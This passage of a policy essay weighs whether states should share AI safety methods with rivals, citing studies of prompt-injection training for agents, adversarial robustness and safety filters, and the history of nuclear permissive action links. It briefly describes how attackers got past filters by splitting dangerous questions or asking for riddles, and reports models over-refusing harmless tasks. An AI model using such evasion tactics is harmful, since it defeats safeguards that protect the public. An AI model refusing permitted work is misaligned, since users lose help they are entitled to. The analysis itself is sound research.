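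Expert opinion shifted as these results came in. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice and notes that available remedies still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

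### Agents that stop working

The largest recent losses in performance are in agents. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection, and developers train models to ignore these instructions. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested models with and without this training on 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging.

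Llama-3-8B, a small open model, completed 86.6 percent of the tasks without the training, 80.4 percent with one training method, and 63.9 percent with another. Mistral-7B fell from 50.5 percent to 14.4 percent with the first method and 1.0 percent with the second. A version that Meta had trained itself lost only a point, although Li and Zhao compared it with a slightly older base model. The worst-affected models often failed at the first step, before reading anything an attacker could have altered, because they refused to use their tools or produced commands that the software could not parse. The software treated each failure as a temporary error and retried until the agent had used up its ten steps.

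The training did not reliably make the models safer either. On 289 attacks designed to avoid obvious warning words, Llama-3-8B refused 82.7 percent before training and 37.4 or 26.7 percent after it. Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned to react to suspicious wording instead of working out what a text was meant to make them do. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how much performance a current agent would lose. But they show that a method presented as a safety measure can make a system both less useful and easier to attack. A country that shared such a method would weaken its rival and make accidents more likely.

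### Robustness to deliberate deception

An image classifier can make serious errors when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The standard defense is adversarial training, which at each step searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the changed picture correctly.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measures how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and explains why. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, an ordinary network classified 92.2 percent of pictures correctly, but an attacker who could slightly alter every pixel reduced this to zero. A network given adversarial training was right on 79.6 percent of unaltered pictures and 41.9 percent of altered ones.

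Their explanation starts from an imaginary classification task. Suppose a navy's network can tell warships from fishing boats by one strong clue, such as a gun turret, which is right 95 percent of the time and which an attacker cannot disguise. It can also use thousands of faint clues in the texture of the picture. Each is barely better than a guess, but together they are right more than 99 percent of the time. An ordinary network relies on the faint clues because they give the best score. An attacker can shift every one of them a little and reverse their combined verdict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in such a task, if the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and a classifier errs on at most a share $\delta$ of ordinary pictures, its accuracy under attack is at most

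$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary pictures can be right at most 19 percent of the time under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the clues themselves. The proof covers only tasks built like this one, and nobody knows how closely the task of classifying real pictures of ships resembles it.

The trade-off has persisted in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones averaged 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower in ordinary accuracy, depending on the pictures and the type of attack. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Robust networks have still improved, and the most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6 percent of ordinary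 pictures and 75.3 percent of attacked ones. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that, on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, its method slightly improved robustness over standard adversarial training and raised ordinary accuracy from 64.0 to 65.5 percent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent, partly because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

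Whether robust training helps a military depends on how often opponents try to fool its networks. Based on figures from Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall than a robust one until opponents have altered about 23 percent of the pictures it sees, after which the robust network does better. The crossover is about 7 percent when the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison is set against the best ordinary one, which scored 99.5 percent, assuming the ordinary network still fails on every altered picture.

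Sharing adversarial training could therefore work against the state that shares it, in both peace and war. In peacetime, when few ships carry deceptive paint, the training could make the rival's network mistake more fishing boats for warships. In war, it would make the network harder to fool with the sharer's decoys and camouflage. The sharer would want the rival's network to be robust, however, in a crisis where a third party tries to trick the rival into firing.

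### The cost of filters

Developers can also put a filter around a model without changing its weights. A classifier, usually a smaller model, checks the requests or the answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. This filter is a restraint in the sense used for weapons. It costs money and wrongly blocks some requests.

The cost of running such filters and the share of requests they refuse have both fallen quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained filters on synthetic examples that they generated from written lists of harmful and harmless topics. Including the harmless topics made the filters over 40 percent more robust, probably because the filters could distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately. The system added about 23 percent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 percent of users' traffic.

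Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the refusals to 0.05 percent. Attackers had been getting past the older filters by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in riddles. The new filter reads each answer together with the question, which made it better at catching these tricks but about 50 percent more expensive than its predecessor. To save money, the team then added a very cheap check that screens every exchange. It reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costlier classifier. The final system costs a fortieth as much as the first version of the new filter, or roughly 1 percent of the cost of running the model. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions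 about weapons of mass destruction.

So a good filter now barely reduces a model's usefulness to ordinary users. The low refusal rate depends on who is asking, because few members of the public ask about anything close to nerve agents, while specialists do so routinely. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Haiku also refused none of the toxin sequences, while the other two models refused more than three quarters of them.

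A filter built for the general public would obstruct the work of a military staff that asks about missiles and targets, much as it would obstruct a biology laboratory, and the staff would have it retuned or removed. Sharing such a filter with a rival would give away hardly any performance, because a filter adds nothing to what the underlying model can do. The more relevant uncertainty is whether a military would keep the filter on.

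### What correlations across many models can show

The experiments described so far compare a model with a changed version of itself. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether models that are more capable in general also score better on safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those tests along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's score on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.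 A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100 percent means the reverse order. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing naturally confusing photographs | 98% |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
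| Expressing the right degree of confidence | 20% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Resisting small deliberate changes to pictures | −42% |
| Not flattering the user by agreeing | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A high correlation weakens the case for sharing a benchmark. The rival's score will probably rise as its models improve, even without help, and a rival trying to raise it may do so by building a stronger model. When the correlation is low, general progress will not solve the safety problem the benchmark measures, so outside help could make a difference, and a better score is less likely to mean a stronger model. The case for helping is strongest when the correlation is negative, because the problem tends to get worse as the rival's models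 improve.

Correlations between benchmark scores across models do not show what a safety method does to a model, because the models differ in size, data and training all at once. For example, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranked 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it takes as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. But when Huang and colleagues compared s1.1-32B with the model it was built from, they found that training in reasoning had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. Both findings can be true if the developers of the three safest models also put more effort into safety training.

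Resistance to attack correlates poorly with capability, but that also doesn't show how the methods for achieving it will affect performance. They left reasoning intact in some experiments and severely impaired agents in others. Those sharing a method can learn which effect to expect only by testing the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues drew on models from 2024 and earlier, and they advise rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

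### From chatbots and photographs to military systems

Safety is easier to separate from ability in a chatbot than in a weapon. Developers can teach a chatbot that knows how to make a nerve agent to refuse to explain it, without trying to improve its chemistry. But fixing a ship-recognition network that mistakes a trawler for a frigate makes it safer by making it more accurate, so the capability externality is nearly the whole effect. In one of the strongest correlations that Ren and colleagues found, image classifiers that do better on ordinary photographs also do better on naturally confusing ones, a category that would include a boat in fog. The chatbot experiments therefore probably understate what a rival would gain from help with testing target recognition.

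Adversarial training may also affect accuracy differently in naval use. The classic experiments let an attacker alter every pixel, while an enemy at sea has to change the ship itself. *ARMOR* (2026) comes closer to this. It trains detectors to find cars in aerial images when examples are scarce and an attacker has put a patch on the car to hide it, and it measures performance with and without an attack. Scarcity matters because Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when a network has few examples to learn from, most clearly with handwritten digits. A navy may have only a handful of pictures of a rival's newest frigate. In that case, adversarial training could improve its network's accuracy whether or not the frigate is disguised.

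The older evidence suggests that adversarial training makes drones perform worse. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, found that the accuracy robots lost through this training outweighed the robustness they gained by a factor of about ten. A drone that steers worse in ordinary conditions is a less effective weapon, but it is also more likely to stray over a border.

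Decision aids built on language models are the closest match to the systems in these experiments. The results suggest that how much safety training hurts performance depends on what the aid does. In experiments on models that handle pictures as well as text, reported in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), safety training mainly hurt performance on tests that require long reasoning and left simple questions about pictures largely unaffected. An aid that describes drone footage might therefore lose little, while one that plans an operation over many steps could lose more. But a public chatbot should refuse to help with an attack, whereas a military decision aid should help with lawful attacks and object to one that breaks the rules of engagement. Results on public chatbots are therefore weak evidence of how often a decision aid would wrongly object.

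None of these studies tested target recognition by radar or infrared, counted how often a military model refuses a legitimate order, or compared a safer and a less safe version of one system against a live opponent. All three matter for sharing, and the live comparison is needed to measure effectiveness. Armed forces may have such results and keep them secret.

The argument against sharing depends most on how much a testing protocol supplied by someone else improves the recipient's system, which these experiments were not designed to measure. Researchers could estimate this by giving two teams the same flawed ship-recognition network and only one of them the protocol. After a few months, they would compare how often each team's network identifies a fishing boat as a target and how often it misses a warship.

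## What happened when nuclear powers shared safety technology

Experiments on models don't include governments, which may refuse help or suspect the helper of sabotage. The closest historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses archives and 20 interviews to study four cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power keep control of its weapons. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia from 1994, but withheld its most sensitive technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around 2001. Much of this history concerns the permissive action link.

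### How a permissive action link works

By 1960 American nuclear bombs were ready for use at allied air bases in Europe. A visiting American delegation found an allied plane on a runway with live bombs aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the delegation, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

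Agnew then proposed a better safeguard in a January 1961 memo. A nuclear bomb cannot go off unless enough current reaches its detonators, so he suggested putting a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon, with a switch that interrupts the arming circuits. A cable would connect the receiver to a socket that the crew could reach. When the crew sent the right code through the socket, the switch would close and the weapon could arm.

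President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks on the weapons were under way, according to the National Security Archive. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might try to fire one. In June 1962 the White House ordered a crash program to fit locks to the weapons in Europe (Executive Office of the President, *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

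The first electromechanical locks took a four-digit code. A thief who tried one code every five seconds could work through all 10,000 in about 14 hours. Later models therefore disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, and the codes grew to six and then twelve digits. A thief could also ignore the code and wire around the lock, so designers buried it inside the warhead and made the weapon ruin itself if anyone tampered with it. Some designs enclosed the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin.

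These changes made the lock much harder to share. The 1962 idea was simply to put a coded switch in the arming circuit where nobody could easily get at it, and any country able to build a bomb could design one. To explain the later version, an American engineer might have to describe how the lock relates to the wiring, explosives and casing around it. The recipient's engineers would have to discuss their own warhead to find out whether the lock would work in it, and a badly fitted lock could stop the weapon from firing when ordered.

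A permissive action link protects against people, while other devices protect against accidents. American designers isolate the firing system behind two switches called strong links. One closes only on a specific signal from the operator, the other only when sensors detect the motion of a real flight. In a crash or a fire, each should fail less than once in a thousand times. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is below

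$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$$

The United States has usually left the operator's signal unclassified, but it keeps the design of the locks secret. Publishing the signal poses little risk because knowing it does not make a fire or a crash more dangerous. A thief who knew the design of a lock could use it to defeat the lock.

### The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as a deliberate one. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He explained the principle but not the wiring. Giving a speech required no negotiation, and no Soviet official had to admit to needing help.

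The speech did the United States little harm because it didn't help anyone defeat a lock. Soviet commanders had more reason to be wary of the locks, since a unit cut off from Moscow could not get the code to unlock its weapons.

Soviet weapons did not get comparable blocking devices until much later, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union needed them less than the United States did. A separate directorate of the defense ministry kept most warheads in storage and would fit them to missiles or load them onto aircraft only on orders from above, although ships' crews took custody of the weapons on board. Soviet bombers apparently never flew patrols with nuclear weapons. The need grew in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began keeping armed missiles in silos.

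By 1991 the Soviet Union had locks on its submarine missiles and the United States had none on its own, according to testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, and Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution told a US Senate subcommittee that all Soviet long-range weapons had these locks, known as permissive action links. The 15,000 smaller Soviet battlefield weapons had fewer locks.

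Other accounts say that the Soviet Union never had permissive action links and relied on people watching one another. They also date the first American approach to 1971 and report that the Soviets were not interested. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a lock. Podvig describes a system in which Soviet forces cannot physically carry out a launch order in peacetime until the national leadership sends a preliminary command. This works much like a lock, but it is in the command network instead of the warhead.

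McNaughton's speech may have encouraged Soviet designers, but none of the evidence here shows that it led to their locks. Pavlov's testimony came nearly three decades after the speech, and Soviet planners had begun a serious study of nuclear command for their own reasons in the late 1960s. As a precedent for AI, the case is good evidence that a state can safely give away a simple idea, but weak evidence that a rival will act on it.

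### Two laboratory exchanges in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials worried that Russia could no longer pay to guard its warheads. The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another in 1992. In 1994 their governments signed the agreement that set up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran until 2005. Scientists from both countries worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament, and exchanged unclassified information on keeping warheads safe.

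Each side feared the other would use the visits to spy. To reduce the risk, they agreed on security guidelines in advance and discussed procedures and general techniques instead of the designs of particular weapons. The scientists also got to know one another over years of joint work, so they could solve technical problems together while each side built and controlled its own equipment.

It is unclear how much safer the exchange made Russian warheads, because changes inside a warhead are secret. Podvig points out that Moscow brought home thousands of battlefield weapons from Eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics, apparently without incident and mostly before any Western help arrived. A recipient may already be competent at safety, and the sharer can then easily take credit for what would have happened anyway.

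In 1994, American laboratories began a similar exchange with China, in which scientists worked on verification and on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Ding's case starts in 1990 and concerns whether the United States would help China with locks for its weapons. The United States gave no such help before or during the laboratory exchange.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on American warheads. The exchange ended amid the uproar. US intelligence agencies had released their own assessment a month earlier. They said that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but they also listed contacts with scientists, published research and China's own work as sources of its progress, and said they could not determine how much each had contributed. Even intelligence services, then, may be unable to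 tell whether an exchange helped a rival improve its weapons.

The two countries later resumed technical work on a less sensitive problem. In *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress describe a project that began in 2009 to convert small research reactors China had built at home and abroad, so that they no longer ran on uranium terrorists could have used in a bomb. The United States paid $1.7 million and agreed to build a test facility in China, and China paid to convert the reactors it had exported. By late 2018 the partners had converted reactors in Ghana and Nigeria.

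### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon, and the Bush administration debated whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the administration had decided against it on legal grounds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not one of the five. Some officials also worried that the locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher level of alert.

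The Pakistanis, for their part, feared that an American lock might contain a secret kill switch. This was reasonable, because a lock is designed to keep a weapon from working, and a foreign supplier who hid an extra code in it could disable the arsenal on the eve of a war. A recipient could search for such a code, but to be sure there was none, it would need to understand the lock about as well as its designers do, in which case it could probably build its own.

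The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, training in the United States and a training center in Pakistan. Pakistan would not let the Americans see how it used much of the equipment, for fear of revealing where its weapons were. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks that Pakistan designed itself. If so, the American refusal to share such locks did not keep Pakistan from having them, though it may have delayed their development.

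### Trust between engineers

Ding attributes the different outcomes to the complexity of the technology and the trust between engineers. A country can share a simple idea in a speech, but complex technology depends on tacit knowledge, such as which tests of a lock are reliable or how a small change to a circuit affects the rest of a warhead. Engineers teach this by working together, which they will do only if they trust one another. The sharer's engineers need to know that their visitors are not trying to learn secrets, and the recipient's need to know that the help is not a trap. By this account, the Russian exchange succeeded because scientists had time to build trust, while ties with Chinese scientists were new and ties with Pakistani scientists hardly existed.

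| Case | Technology in question | Ties between weapons scientists | Situation of the recipient | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple coded switch | Few | Most warheads in storage | Described the idea in public |
| China, 1990–1999 | Lock built into the warhead | New, then cut off | Small arsenal, recognized nuclear power | Withheld the lock, worked on material security |
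| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Lock built into the warhead | Almost none | New arsenal, outside the treaty | Withheld the lock, gave guards equipment and training |
| Russia, 1994–2005 | Methods for warhead safety and security | Growing from 1992 | Large arsenal, little money | Exchanged unclassified methods |

The pattern fits Ding's argument, but it also fits other explanations. Domestic politics clearly ended the Chinese exchange, since the technology was no more complex in June 1999 than in April. But politics after the Cox report cannot explain why the United States had already withheld the lock for years.

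Law explains the limits on American sharing with Pakistan well, but it is a poor explanation for China, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as a nuclear power. American secrecy rules also covered warhead designs in the Russian case, so the participants kept to unclassified matters. This suggests that a government with a strong enough reason can find something useful to share within legal limits.

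How a recipient deploys its nuclear weapons and how quickly it can fire them affect how much it wants a lock. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads in storage in 1962, and China kept its warheads apart from its missiles in the 1990s, so guards and distance already gave both countries some of the protection a lock would provide. Ding's theory is mainly about whether a transfer is feasible, so it explains less about why a recipient might have little interest in a lock.

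The biggest weakness in the comparison is that Russia in the 1990s was barely a rival. Its government was short of money, wanted good relations with the West and was dismantling warheads. Russia is the only country with which the United States shared complex methods at length, and scientific trust grew there alongside political friendship, so we can't tell whether that trust alone would have been enough.

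The technologies also became more complex over time. The only simple one in the comparison is from the 1960s, when almost everything else was different too. Ding studied only one sharer, the United States. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity, trust, politics, law and posture when these tend to change together.

The reactor conversions suggest that secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to sharing technology than complexity. Engineers had to redesign each reactor's core to produce the same stream of neutrons from much weaker fuel. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress compare this to changing a car's fuel while keeping its performance and engine size. American and Chinese engineers did this work together ten years after the Cox report, when trust between their governments was limited. The work did not involve warheads, so neither side had to show the other anything it would need in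 a war. If the same holds for AI, a complicated test would be easier to share when engineers can run it on a civilian system, even if it requires a lot of hands-on teaching.

### Effects on military effectiveness

Ding studies when states can share safety technology, and a transfer that succeeds in that sense may still be a military mistake. None of the four cases includes a measurement of how much stronger the recipient became. A lock's military value comes from what commanders feel able to do once they have it, since it does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. The best evidence on this is from the United States.

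The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the locks at first. They argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness" and that readiness mattered more. Some of the opposition was personal. According to a message to a cryptography mailing list, *When your security is too secure*, senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and saw the order as a sign that he distrusted them.

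The military came to accept the locks because they let it spread weapons over many sites in a period of tension. An enemy would find the weapons harder to destroy, and headquarters would still control their use. Progress on the locks also let shipments to NATO resume after Kennedy had halted them. The locks were designed as a restraint, but the assurance they gave led the United States to field more weapons. If a Soviet general had concluded from McNaughton's speech that locks would give his own forces the same freedom, the United States would have faced a nuclear force that was better controlled and harder to destroy.

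Safety devices have also made nuclear weapons less reliable. The W47, a warhead for American submarine missiles, had a wire of boron and cadmium in its core to absorb neutrons and prevent a chain reaction. Arming the warhead meant pulling the wire out, but after time in storage the wire tended to break as it was removed. For a while, much of the submarine fleet carried defective warheads. A rival that copied this device would have made its warheads safer but unknowingly lost a good part of its deterrent.

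In Pakistan, the helicopters and night-vision goggles given in place of the lock were probably more useful to the military than the lock would have been. Soldiers can use that equipment against any enemy, including India, whereas a lock only controls who can fire a weapon that Pakistan already has. A government that refuses to share a safety device because it is sensitive should therefore compare the device's military usefulness with that of whatever it will give instead. The reactor conversions are a clearer case. The engineers aimed to keep performance the same, and they succeeded. The Nigerian reactor worked as well as before, although the share of the explosive isotope in its fuel fell from 90 to 13 percent.

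A military can also install a lock without relying on it. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons had no permissive action links, 12 years after Kennedy's order. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. Blair has also written that the launch code for American land-based missiles was for years eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, cautions that this story confuses permissive action links with other controls on use. Even so, a lock with a code of all zeros offers little protection, and a foreign government that had supplied the idea would have no way of knowing how the code was set.

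During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters reportedly seized President Gorbachev's instructions for ordering a nuclear launch. According to the testimony in the Los Angeles Times, the safeguards would have stopped them from firing long-range missiles, and the commanders of the navy, air force and rocket forces had also agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Blair found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on the views of individual officers.

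### A permissive action link for AI

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and one of its members, Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, called for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link. Such a device would benefit its owner as well as everyone else, so a rival might adopt it without being paid or threatened, and the United States could describe it without giving away a weapon.

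The analogy works best for the physical part of an autonomous weapon. An armed drone could carry a switch in its firing circuit that closes only when it receives a coded authorization, valid for a certain area and a few hours. The AI that steers the drone would not have the code and could not produce it. Engineers could build the switch from simple parts and inspect it fully, whereas they cannot fully inspect a neural network. As in 1962, one power could explain the idea to its rival in a sentence. The rival could then build its own switch and keep its own codes, so it would have no reason to fear a foreign kill switch.

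But such a switch would not prevent most of the accidents that worry people about military AI. A permissive action link controls who can fire a weapon. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the American crews were authorized to operate the system, but it mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Similarly, the link would not stop a drone from attacking a fishing boat after a commander had unlocked it.

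The second strong link in a nuclear weapon seems closer to what AI needs, because it checks the weapon's situation instead of the operator's authority. A missile warhead arms only after its sensors detect strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. Designers can rely on this sequence because they know the physics of the flight, and a warhead that falls off a truck will not go through it. They could similarly require that a drone has left its base and reached the authorized area. But no equally simple signal distinguishes a warship from a trawler in fog. The network makes that judgment, and checking it would require another system that can recognize ships.

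AI models are also harder to lock than warheads because their weights can be copied. Modern nuclear locks are so hard to defeat because tampering can make the warhead unusable, leaving the thief with nothing. This doesn't work for a file, since someone who steals the weights can make copies and attack them one after another. Developers can encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips holding the key, but a thief who once gets hold of the decrypted weights can run them anywhere.

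The locks also suit weapons that nobody expects to use. No country has fired a nuclear weapon in war since these locks came into existence, so the delay while a crew enters a code has done little harm. Drones, however, may attack many times a day, often while the enemy is jamming their communications. The Joint Chiefs' old complaint about readiness would then apply to every mission, and commanders would be tempted to issue codes that cover a whole front for a month.

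The closest nuclear precedent for sharing an AI testing protocol depends on how much the sharer includes. Advice to search for a network's worst failures resembles McNaughton's speech, and the United States has already shared much more than that by publishing its test guidebooks. Teaching a rival's engineers to run that search on a system they have built is more like the Russian exchange. The rival's engineers would need to show at least some of their system's failures, and the sharer's engineers would need to reveal how they look for them. A written procedure has an advantage over a weapon lock because the recipient can read every line and write its own software to carry it out. Ready-made testing software would raise the same worry about hidden code that Pakistan had.

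## What standards, test methods, test results and test-range visits reveal

How much a state gives away by sharing testing material depends on what it shares. A rival learns little from a rule that a drone must turn back when it loses contact, because its own engineers would have thought of much the same rule. But with a table of the drone's failures by weather, the rival can attack in the conditions where the drone fails most often.

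### Four risks in four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating on AI safety: joint work may advance what AI can do everywhere, help a rival more than its partner, expose secrets, or give a partner openings for sabotage. They look for these risks in four areas. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures and good practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations measure a model's abilities and safety.

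| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, unless a check uncovers something new | Unlikely, with the same exception | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a cheater pass |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Little, if both sides know the content | Little, if the protocol avoids sensitive detail | Little, though states may bend standards to their own advantage |
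| Infrastructure | Possible, since it has many uses | Limited, since partners can watch its use | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Backdoors and misuse of computers |
| Evaluations | Indirectly, if developers chase a score | Yes, through elicitation and targets | Depends on the subject | Little for shared questions, more for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification and protocols as easier to share because both mostly involve what the parties already know. Confirming how much computing power a developer used does not improve its model, and a protocol usually describes existing practice.

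If a rival already knows everything in a protocol, sharing it will make the rival's systems neither much more effective nor much safer. An agreement might still get a hurried military to do what it already knew it should. Sharing a protocol that teaches the recipient something carries more risk. A written procedure for finding a ship-recognition network's worst failures may look like a protocol, but it contains an evaluation method, which belongs to an area that Bucknall and colleagues rate as harder to share.

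The favorable rating for verification applies more to research on the mechanisms than to their use. American and Chinese engineers could design a tamper-proof seal for AI chips without entering each other's military data centers, but inspectors would eventually have to enter them to check the seals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the risk of revealing sensitive information to verifiers as a central obstacle to many forms of verification.

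Evaluations may be easier to share than their rating suggests, at least on some subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, lists certain risk evaluations among the areas where developers lose little by collaborating. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. Bucknall and colleagues likewise see little danger in sharing tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers, but they worry about sharing tests of skills such as hacking. The subject of a test therefore seems to matter more than which of the four areas it falls into. The comparison with aircraft makers also fits weapons poorly, because a rival power could use a more reliable weapon against the country that helped improve it, and Boeing and Airbus face no such risk from each other.

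Bucknall and colleagues' ratings help a government avoid harm, but they were not meant to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. Cooperation in a safe area can still have almost no benefit.

### What a rival can already read

Sharing transfers a gain only if the recipient lacks what it receives. The public American and British material already covers a lot:

- The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers live-fire tests as well as operational ones. It draws some of its authority from Directive 3000.09, the department's public policy on autonomous weapons.
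- In its 2025 guidebook on AI, the Department of Defense covers how to check training data, count a classifier's errors by type and prove some properties of a component mathematically.
- A briefing from CSIAC (2025), a US defense information center for cybersecurity, lists guidance on testing how well military systems withstand cyberattack. The guidance has an online appendix on AI-enabled systems. Only people with a military access card can open the appendix on "specialized assets".
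- Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, is free to download.

Chinese readers can find this material without searching American websites. One Chinese report-sharing site lists the AI guidebook, with a date of February 27, 2025, as the Department of Defense's *人工智能赋能系统研制试验与鉴定指南手册* (2025).

The public material has gaps where a rival might most want help. The AI guidebook leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions. A Chinese tester could learn a lot from it about testing a ship-recognition network but less about testing a planning aid built on a language model. A rival also can't download tacit knowledge, such as the craft of running a range. Richard and colleagues say public documents cover too little of this informal side of testing.

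Measuring the gain also requires knowing how well the rival tests now. American documents cannot show this, and neither can the review by Richard and colleagues, which centered on Western practice. Bucknall and colleagues mention that 17 companies signed voluntary safety commitments published by a Chinese government think tank. CNAS reports that the Chinese military wants to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems, so it has a growing need for tests. But neither fact shows how good the military's tests are. An official would need intelligence on Chinese practice to support a claim that a particular protocol would put China months ahead, or that China already has it.

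### How a test of hacking skill can help a rival

Suppose the United States gives China a protocol for testing whether a language model can break into computer networks. The purpose is defensive, since China would learn that a model is dangerous before releasing it or losing control of it. The protocol describes practice networks, how to run the model on them, how to score its progress, and which score counts as too dangerous. Sharing it could help China in two ways, and could also expose the United States.

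The first kind of help is elicitation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a model's score depends on the way testers run it. They raised the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They also had the model summarize its work when its working memory filled up, and let it try again after a wrong answer. With a larger token budget, scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by about as much on a set of 12 hard mathematics problems. On a medical test and a software test, the gain was only 0.3 points.

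They also used results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit, although the bar for "improving" was low. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the growth rate as

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where $y(B)$ is the score in percentage points at budget $B$. They called growth weak if $g$ was below 1. Since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, a model cleared the bar if the last doubling of its budget added just 0.3 points.

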